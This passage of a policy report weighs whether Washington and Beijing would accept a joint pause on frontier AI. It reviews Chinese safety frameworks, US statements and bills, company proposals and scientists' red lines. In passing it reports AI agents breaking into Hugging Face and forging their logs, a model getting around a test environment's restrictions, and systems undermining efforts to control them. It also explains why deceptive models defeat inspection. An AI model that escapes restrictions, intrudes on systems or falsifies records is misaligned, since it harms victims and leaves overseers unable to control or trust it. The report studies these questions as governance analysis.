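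A developer could do all of this while training its next model as fast as its chips allowed. But taken literally, the requirement that AI "always" stay under control means that a developer has to wait if nobody can show that its next model will. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, came close to this position in 2023 when he told the Security Council that mankind needed "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". However, a stop button is for a system that already exists, and Zhang did not propose holding back from building one.

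Control also has a political meaning. On September 13 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes his main concern as the risk that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could destroy social stability, with cyber threats second. He did not mention human extinction. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. Some of the AI that Chen wants under control is therefore American, and slowing Chinese developers would not reduce the threat from it. He might reasonably conclude that China needs stronger models of its own for defence.

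The standards committee also counts export controls as a safety risk. Under supply-chain security, in the same chapter as data poisoning and faulty shutdowns, it complained that "individual countries" use technological monopolies to cut others off from chips, software and tools. By this definition, an American negotiator who offers to discuss AI safety but not chips is leaving out part of the subject.

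### The reply to the September calls

On September 12, Amodei asked the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for a coordinated slowdown. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on September 14, calling the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

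TC260 published its third framework, which warns about self-improving AI, on the same day. The timing was probably a coincidence, since the committee released the document at the opening of a national cybersecurity week as part of a yearly cycle, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). But together, the two statements suggest that Beijing objected to the alarm, and probably to the people raising it, without denying the danger.

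Many Chinese observers think that Americans want a slowdown in order to stay ahead. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong called Amodei's letter an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead". George Chen, the consultant who had welcomed the incident channel, said that Xi saw AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and would follow his own agenda. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* had reported in May that some Chinese observers believe the United States asks for negotiations and guardrails when its lead in a technology is small, and relies on pressure when its lead is large.

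Whether a slowdown would preserve the American lead depends on its design. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind. If both countries halve their speed, China will take sixteen months to reach today's American level, and the United States will still be ahead. If both accept a ceiling at today's American level, China can continue at full speed and catch up in eight months, provided it has enough chips. Amodei proposed the first kind of slowdown, and he said again that month that the United States should not sell China advanced chips. The Chinese suspicion is a fair response to that combination, but it is a much weaker objection to a pause at a fixed level.

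### The case that Beijing would join a pause

Bessent argues that the United States can't pause because China won't. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reported hearing this argument often, including from people who admitted they were not experts on China. The opposing argument is that China's leaders fear losing control of AI, would gain from a halt because they are behind, and can order their companies to stop. If all three claims are true, Beijing should accept a pause that Washington also accepts.

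Xi's speech, the frameworks and *Qiushi* are evidence that China's fear of losing control of AI is real, but not of how strong it is compared with other fears. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An official who believes that will fund monitoring and testing, and will see a pause as a large sacrifice to solve a problem that engineers can handle.

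Some people in the Chinese industry also suspect that the danger is mainly a problem for whoever leads the race. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, which designs China's best AI chips, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. He suggested that its developers "may need to speed up their pace" to get there (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). There was already some evidence that Chinese AI had reached that point, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had gotten around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August.

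China is not far behind the United States. In the spring of 2026, the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, the research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of seven months, and Amodei guessed six to twelve, according to Geopolitechs. If China expects to lose the race, it has a reason to want it stopped. But the gap is small enough to make catching up look possible, and if China expects to catch up, it would prefer to stop later, from a better position.

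China's growth plans give it a further reason to continue. Under its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, the government wants to spread AI through the whole economy and sharply raise productivity. Most of that gain would come from using models in factories, hospitals and offices, and existing models would stay in use during a pause on training beyond the frontier. Yang argues that competition is already moving from the size of models to their practical application, where he thinks China is strongest. If Chinese planners agree with him, a frontier pause would hurt them less than it would hurt the American companies whose business depends on having the best model. But he also worries that China has too often followed others, and he wants it to learn to lead, which it could not do during a pause.

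Company leaders have a more direct interest in continuing to develop self-improving AI. Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), described recursive self-improvement as a critical pathway to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental work. He also warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. A company short of chips has a particular reason to want AI that can find ways to train AI with fewer chips.

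Chinese companies struck jacquesthibs as starting to believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. This would explain why Tang names the risk but pursues the technology anyway. Someone who expects AI progress to level off at about the ability of a good engineer has little reason to fear automating engineering. People at these companies are the least authoritative voices in China's system, and the Party could overrule them, but officials probably learn much of what they know about frontier AI from them.

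### Whether the Party can order a stop

China's domestic rules are the best evidence that it could restrain its companies. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company has to file a model with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public, and the regulator can refuse it. The May guidelines add duties for agents. Beijing's power over open releases and exports, which it showed again in October, is further evidence.

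These controls all apply when a model is released or put to use. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company keeps internal, so they don't cover the training runs that a pause would have to stop. The safety framework covers development, but it is not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could use it as a standard for judging companies, and that following it would earn a company its users' trust (CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Companies may commission outside safety assessments, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside them. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, said in August that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. If that law covered training, it would be a real sign that China was preparing for a limit.

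The Party could order companies to restrict frontier training, and their executives would not challenge the order in court. Secret evasion would be a bigger problem than open defiance. Beijing banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, yet researchers at Cambridge University estimated that about a fifth of the world's mining was in China by the start of 2022. Mining, like training, needs only chips, power and a building. A frontier training run is much larger and harder to hide than one miner's machines, but a local government that has paid for a data centre may not inspect it closely.

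Open models are another difficulty, since Beijing benefits from them. Foreign companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap and downloadable, and the Hugging Face break-in gave supporters of open models a good argument. Hugging Face used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after finding more tightly restricted American models less useful. Shengyu Liu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote in September that frontier intelligence should be available to everyone cheaply and openly, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. The third framework acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer can't repair every copy. Even so, Zhong wants all countries to encourage open release. A Chinese government that joined a pause would probably try to keep its existing models in circulation, and might ask American companies to open theirs.

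### An organisation for everyone

Beijing has put much of its diplomatic effort into a forum poorly suited to a bilateral pause. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation body in July 2025, and China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization a year later. TC260 describes it in the third framework as a platform for countries to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. In September, Singapore was considering an invitation to join a China-led AI bloc, apparently this organization.

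An organisation of this kind lets Beijing speak for countries that want more AI and have no frontier developers to restrain. Geopolitechs reported that some analysts feared a quick deal with Washington would look like government by two powers and weaken China's claim to represent developing countries. The two governments could still agree on a pause and bring it to the wider body afterwards. But members with no frontier models would have much more reason to ask for access to existing models than for a pause.

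### Promising signals and sceptical readings

MIRI's July 2026 collection is the fullest case for optimism. Seven of its twelve entries quote or describe Chinese leaders, diplomats and documents the government issued or signed. The other five concern scientists and policy scholars, and one scientist, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears in four of them. None of the seven official entries proposes slowing or stopping development. The closest, apart from Zhang's stop button, is Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". The entries support MIRI's claim that China has long been willing to engage on global AI governance, but they don't show that it would accept a pause.

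The collection leaves out what may be the most direct call for slowness in a Party outlet. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), Zeng said it was better to slow down slightly and lay a solid foundation for safety than to rush and risk leading human society into irreversible danger. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an English version in February under the words "Better slow than sorry". Editors of the Party's main newspaper print such statements deliberately. But Zeng is an adviser, and he has also signed international calls for a pause. In the interview he placed the heavier duty on developed countries with advanced technology, so a Chinese official could agree with him fully and still conclude that the United States should slow down first.

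Sceptics can explain much of the official record in the same way. Talk of human control requires no concessions from China, appeals to developing countries and puts the blame on Washington. Zhong's commentary openly blames the United States, citing the OpenAI break-in as proof that America's market-led approach pays too little attention to safety. In the unofficial talks that Geopolitechs described, Chinese experts asked why the United States did not start by regulating itself if it was so worried.

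Much of the Chinese material on keeping AI under human control is for domestic readers, including three Chinese-language editions of a technical framework, duties for developers of AI agents, and an article on human survival in a journal for Party officials. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would not need these, so the concern is probably sincere. The wish to catch up is probably sincere too, and development comes first wherever the documents address both. On this evidence, Beijing would accept common tests or a ban on particular uses well before it accepted a pause.

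The September reply is weaker evidence of a refusal than it looks, because the US government had not proposed a slowdown. Guo was responding to a debate that American executives and researchers had started. On the day Guo spoke, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. Xi has never had to say whether he would accept a joint pause if Washington offered one.

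## What the United States means by guardrails

By early December 2026 the United States had not made such an offer, and Americans with influence over the decision disagreed about whether it should. Most of them talk about "guardrails". Depending on the speaker, the word can mean prosecuting people after something goes wrong, promises companies make about themselves, a government test before release, or a legal limit on how fast models improve. A pause would need something like the last of these, and President Trump has not endorsed one.

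### What Trump has said

The White House called American technological dominance a national security imperative in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*. Most of the plan is about growth. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the removal of regulations, federal funding that takes account of each state's attitude to AI, and support for open-source models. It also lists safety measures such as research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations and biosecurity. But the restrictions the plan proposes are mainly aimed at foreign adversaries. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, identifies export controls, protection of intellectual property and national security screening as the plan's tools against them.

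After the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown on Saturday, September 12, 2026, Trump pushed back on each of the next few days. He first blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). On Sunday he suggested to reporters that he didn't want to fall behind China. On Monday he posted that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, adding "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and writing that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). In a second post that day, he asked why company leaders wanted regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and compared fears about AI safety to the allegations behind his first-term impeachments (Schwartz (2026),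 in *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails*).

These posts mix two arguments. One is that the United States would lose to China if it slowed down. The other is that the president can already deal with any company that misbehaves. This second argument leaves control to the president's personal discretion, so it is compatible with quite harsh control.

On September 22 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his White House summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). He was partly right about China, which had dismissed the calls for a slowdown ten days before Trump's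 post. But China requires companies to file their chatbots with a regulator before launch, and a few hours after the post Xi said at the White House that AI must always be under human control.

Prosecution by the Justice Department is a reasonable guardrail against people who use AI to commit crimes. It works poorly against a model that breaks into computers without instructions, because prosecutors in hacking cases generally have to show that somebody intended the break-in. Prosecution also comes only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a few hacked servers, but supporters of a pause most fear an accident so severe that nobody could prosecute anyone afterward.

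The accord that six companies signed on September 29 is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) stressed in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu reported that it has "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and that it mentions future "laws or regulations" without describing any. Trump compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote as though the job were done.

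In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presented the meeting as a rejection of global rules. But he told NBC the same day that minimum guardrails would be good. By the next morning, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) had reported that the two presidents wanted to cooperate on safety rules.

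Trump may see no contradiction here. The rules he attacked in September would have come from the United Nations or Congress and would have constrained him. An arrangement with Xi would leave him in charge of the American side. Bessent's incident channel fits the same pattern. He may instead be telling each audience what it wants to hear, and the absence of any published text on guardrails two weeks after Shenzhen is consistent with that. If the first reading is right, a pause would have a better chance as a personal deal with Xi than as a treaty or a domestic law, at least until January 2029.

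### What the administration did in June

By then, the administration had treated American developers more strictly than these speeches suggest. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not regain access until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

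This is the best available evidence that Washington can stop an American developer quickly. The government did not need a new statute, and Anthropic, one of the most valuable companies in the country, complied. After those nineteen days, an American negotiator would have trouble convincing Beijing that the president lacks the power to restrain private companies.

The episode is much weaker evidence that Washington could enforce a pause. Export controls govern who may receive a technology. They were enough to take two finished models away from customers, but nothing in the public record suggests that officials told Anthropic to stop training the next one or using the withdrawn models for its own research. A company can comply fully with such an order while developing more capable models. Beijing's controls over its own developers also allow this.

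Beijing might also doubt the motive. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September Trump mocked its chief executive as someone "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". A Chinese official could conclude that the president was punishing a company he dislikes, which would be little evidence of whether he would restrain one he likes. Published rules would help settle the matter, but in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders could not tell what would cause a model to fail.

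### What the companies asked for

The September calls came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry, accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei published his essay on September 12. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

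Endorsing a slower pace committed them to very different things. Amodei set out three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
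2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers should control the pace and promised evaluators the same employee-level access, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026). Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, but that is hardly a proposal.

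Amodei includes China only in the third step, and with conditions. The United States would keep its chip export controls, and he argues that a coordinated strategy would allow more time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". That wording confirms many Chinese observers' suspicion that the United States wants to preserve its lead.

On September 23 Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei asked governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems for checking each other's commitments, and then a global system of alerts. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). These requests are more modest than the limits on the rate of progress in Amodei's essay eleven days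 earlier, presumably because the Council includes governments that would veto anything larger. Three days before the meeting, Bessent had offered China a bilateral version of the alerts, but without the verification that Amodei wanted to put in place first, so each side would have to rely on the other's honesty.

In November Amodei added an outline for American legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also cap the speed of AI-driven AI research, to keep self-improvement from becoming fully recursive, and regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole. The cap on self-improvement is the most interesting part for a deal with China, because it would restrict one dangerous activity and leave ordinary product development alone. But it would be hard to define, because AI already writes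 most of the code at the large developers, and legislators would have to specify when AI help with research becomes fully recursive self-improvement.

Amodei still opposes a pause. He believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. The choice between pacing and pausing depends on whether the optimism is justified. If a year or two of extra safety work is likely to be enough, a slower pace is the less disruptive remedy, but if nobody knows how much work is needed, a fixed rate of progress only changes when the problems occur.

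### Who disagreed

ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) appeared four days after the essay. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told NBC News the following week that he did not share the other executives' view of what the industry needed. Meta's models trail those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a freeze hurts companies that are behind by taking away their chance to catch up. The American industry therefore has a smaller version of the dispute between the United States and China, though Meta's position doesn't make Zuckerberg wrong. A week later he signed the White House accord, which included no request that anyone slow down.

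Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that he worried less about powerful AI than about a few companies and countries controlling it. Roytburg makes the related point that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing requirements of the regime that OpenAI and Anthropic favour. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but is suspicious of him because Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wants regulation from outside the industry. His argument is a reason not to let companies set the pace, and if anything it supports having governments set it.

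Sacks objected that if Altman and Amodei want to go slower, they can do it without a regulatory framework. Altman gave him some support at the Security Council, saying that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. The reply is that a company can sustain a short delay alone but not a long one. If it drops out of the lead for a year, it loses the customers and investors who pay for its safety work, while other companies keep advancing. Sacks is still right that a company can slow down alone for the first few months, and the companies have been vague about how much of the delay they would accept alone.

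The vagueness is partly due to the sums involved. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". In the same week, OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately.

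### Congress and the public

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three large proposals to regulate frontier AI, all reviewed in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by Transformer, an AI policy publication. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a fourth proposal in September that would go much further.

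| Proposal | Main backer | What it would add | Reach over the speed of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | The regulator, evaluations and blocking power common to all three bills, without binding federal safety standards | Little, beyond the power to block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Indirect, since a model that can't go on sale earns less |
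| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A bipartisan group with one Republican | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for what models do to third parties unintentionally | Direct: the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits; a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Direct: a pause on advanced AI development |

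Sanders and Casar use superintelligence in its older sense. Their list of precursor traits is so broad that Reason, a libertarian magazine, titled its criticism *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban is close to Amodei's proposed cap on self-improvement.

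The SAFE AI draft would be the most useful to a negotiator because it would give an American president legal power to cap the growth of capabilities. The president could offer to set the cap at an agreed level if China did the same, and could put evaluators in place to prove it. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, which seems unlikely, the cap would not be available until about July 2028, six months before the next president takes office. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June essay by Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a day to say hello to another tree, and the draft's timetable seems to support the comparison.

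None of the four bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The House speaker has ruled out a moratorium. Any bill also needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of respondents welcomed a slowdown, which suggests that voters favour one more than their leaders do. Schwartz cites a Gallup survey from March in which nearly half of respondents strongly opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area. Neither result shows that the public wants a pause with China. People object to data centres because of noise, water use and electricity bills as well as concerns about AI models, and a slowdown is easy to support when the question doesn't mention its drawbacks. Support would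 probably fall if pollsters asked about slowing down while China continued, and rise if they asked about a deal that bound both countries.

### Whether Washington would join a pause

The argument that the United States would agree to mutual restraint rests on four claims: the government has seen enough accidents to take the danger seriously, it showed in June that it can control its companies, a lead is worth little if nobody can use the leading models safely, and a president who makes a deal with Xi can ensure that the United States keeps it. Each claim has some support, but some are stronger than others.

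The administration is not united in believing that AI could escape human control. Bessent has discussed uncontrolled agents with his Chinese counterpart, and the effort put into an incident channel implies that some officials take the danger seriously, but the president has publicly called it a hoax. The administration's actions also suggest more concern about who gets hold of a powerful model than about what the model might do by itself, since export controls restrict who can obtain technology. Officials worried about access want secrecy and a bigger lead. Washington has a reason to halt its own developers in exchange for a Chinese halt only if it fears what the models might do by themselves. Another serious accident could quickly change the administration's view, particularly if the victim were a government.

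The claim about control over companies is the strongest of the four. Washington has stopped releases, and several of the companies it would have to restrain are asking for rules, but it has not yet tried to stop training. Lifland and colleagues think it has the authority to do so, though a company in Meta's position would have good reason to challenge that in court. Even a few months of litigation would matter if China were monitoring the agreement for signs of cheating.

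Almost nobody in American politics or industry offers to give up the country's lead over China. Trump celebrates it, Bessent wants to keep it, and Amodei promises that pacing would preserve it. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Trump arguing at the September summit for unfettered development to keep the country's edge. A pause at a fixed level would let China catch up to that level, so it would require the concession that all of these people have ruled out. The counterargument is that a lead of seven or eight months in models too dangerous to release has little commercial or military value. This is sensible, but it would persuade only a government that already believed the models were that dangerous.

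A promise would also have to survive a change of president. Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the Geneva channel lapsed after the same election. Trump's successor could drop a Trump–Xi understanding just as easily. A statute or a treaty would be harder to undo, although the United States has left arms-control treaties before. Trump does have unusual freedom to accept a guardrail, because he has spent the year attacking them and few Republicans would accuse him of being soft on China or captured by the safety movement. He could probably get Republicans to accept a pause more easily than a Democratic president could. But his position moved from "exactly where it is" to "minimum guardrails" in eight weeks, and Beijing cannot know whether it would change again soon after he signed an agreement.

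## Red lines drawn up by Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists from China and the West have asked for firmer limits on AI than the US or Chinese government has offered. Since 2023, a group that includes some of the field's best-known researchers has argued for red lines, and in 2024 it listed five. Neither government has adopted any of them, and by late 2026 the best models had arguably crossed at least one.

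A red line rules out a behaviour or use completely. A capability threshold is a test result that requires the developer to act, such as by testing more or delaying release. A developer whose model reaches it has not broken a rule. A pause stops development beyond a set level even if no model has misbehaved. In cybersecurity, a red line might forbid AI agents from breaking into a hospital's network on their own. A threshold might require a developer to withhold any model that managed the break-in during a test, and a pause might forbid training anything stronger than today's best model.

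A red line can forbid a model from doing something or forbid anyone from building a model that can do it. Developers often can't choose which skills a model picks up in training, so a ban on an ability could force them to stop training altogether, much as a pause would.

### From Ditchley to London

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists nineteen signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions. They asked governments to define red lines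 and to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies, but they did not name the lines. They also wanted developers to satisfy regulators during training as well as before release, which neither the United States nor China requires today.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing the following March, names five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. The new signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; and two people from Chinese developers, Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The next day, the scientists presented the red lines to their hosts, senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the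 organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was about how to enforce the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds for models that might be approaching a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training. The signatories included Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic.

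The group met in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI deception. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories wrote that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take. Two of the signatories worked for the research academy under China's industry ministry. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the statement as more urgent than the earlier ones, which had mostly placed such risks in the future.

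The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, focused on people who misuse AI. In their statement, which appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the scientists warned that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and that biological misuse was "not far behind". They asked for capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, written into "a legal compact" rather than left to voluntary promises. They did not use the term "red line", and they mentioned loss of control only briefly, near the end.

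The scientists' demands became milder as models grew more capable. In Beijing, they wanted to forbid certain abilities. In Shanghai, they concentrated on actions. In London, they accepted that models would have dangerous abilities and asked developers to delay releasing those models and to give verified defenders access first. The scientists never withdrew the Beijing lines, but banning abilities that models already had would have meant recalling those models. The London requests are much easier for a government to accept, though they are also further from a pause.

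### Testing the Beijing lines

Rivals can base an agreement on a red line only if both can recognise a violation and an outsider, such as a foreign inspector or a victim, has some chance of seeing it.

The line on **replication and improvement** forbids systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. This includes building a new system of similar or greater ability. Copying is easier to define than improvement, because it means the same model is running somewhere that nobody approved. An outsider might notice a copy on their own servers but would not see one inside the developer's data centre.

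The red line on self-improvement is much harder to apply now that AI does part of the developers' research. A researcher who approves an overnight run of a thousand experiments has given explicit approval, at least formally. The requirement for human assistance is stricter, but people's share of the work shrinks gradually, and there may be no clear point at which their help stops being necessary. A rival government would see better models arriving faster, but it could not tell whether the cause was self-improvement, more chips or a productive year for the human researchers.

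The ban on **power-seeking** applies to actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence, and nobody has defined "unduly". An agent that rents extra servers to finish a job gains some power, and whether that violates the ban depends on what its owner wanted. An inspector would need the agent's logs to find out, but an agent can forge them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

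The line on **weapons of mass destruction** is probably the most testable. It forbids systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to design such weapons, or that violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. To test a model, researchers can give it to one group of people, give another group only the internet, and compare the results. The London signatories cite controlled studies of this kind in which models substantially helped people write virology protocols. No one has settled how much help is too much, so some models may already be over the line. Outsiders can test an openly released model, but they need the developer's consent to test an unreleased one, and neither state would readily let the other learn what weapons information its models can provide. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong Ting of Tsinghua, argues that scientists should develop independent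 checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets.

Under the red line on **cyberattacks**, no AI system should be *able* to carry out autonomous attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Two years later in London, several of the same scientists wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The Hugging Face break-in that July may not have caused large enough losses to qualify, but the line covers abilities as well as completed attacks, so on a plain reading the best models of 2026 cross it. On that reading, governments should have shut down every copy under the Ditchley rule, but developers went on releasing stronger models.

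There was a reasonable argument for doing so, because a model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for the engineers who have to fix them. Hugging Face itself used an AI model to analyse the attack. A strict ban would take this tool away from defenders in any country that obeyed it. Even the victim of an attack would struggle to prove that nobody had ordered it.

The line on **deception** is the hardest for an outside observer to verify. It forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross one of the other lines. A system that did this successfully would pass every test, so inspectors can catch only systems that deceive badly or occasionally. Checking the other four lines depends on this one, since a test for bomb-making knowledge proves little if the model can hide that knowledge.

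### Later lists

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tried to express red lines as test scores. According to Concordia AI, their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* of July 2025 sets red lines and early-warning indicators in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. Unlike the Beijing red lines, the framework includes persuasion and collusion but does not list power-seeking separately.

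The laboratory then tested 18 leading models. None had crossed a red line, and none had reached even the warning level for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. A year later, those results are no longer reassuring, because the models of 2026 have raised the most concern in those two areas. The framework is a voluntary guideline, and the reliability of its scores depends on the quality of the tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes tests for extreme risks in both countries as new and largely unstandardised, and notes that models change after release. Zhang Ya-Qin has called for continued investment in research to define red lines (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025).

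The Global Call for AI Red Lines was a much broader campaign. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with means of enforcement, by the end of 2026, but left the choice of lines to governments. Russell told reporters at the launch that companies could comply by not building human-level AI until they knew how to make it safe. A line like that would amount to a pause of unknown length.

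With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no such agreement exists. Later work has broadened the subject. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), the report of a follow-up meeting, covers seven kinds of risk, from the psychological exploitation of children to lethal autonomous weapons. A long list attracts more supporters, but Washington and Beijing would have to agree on every item, and Trump has already rejected global control of AI.

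### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

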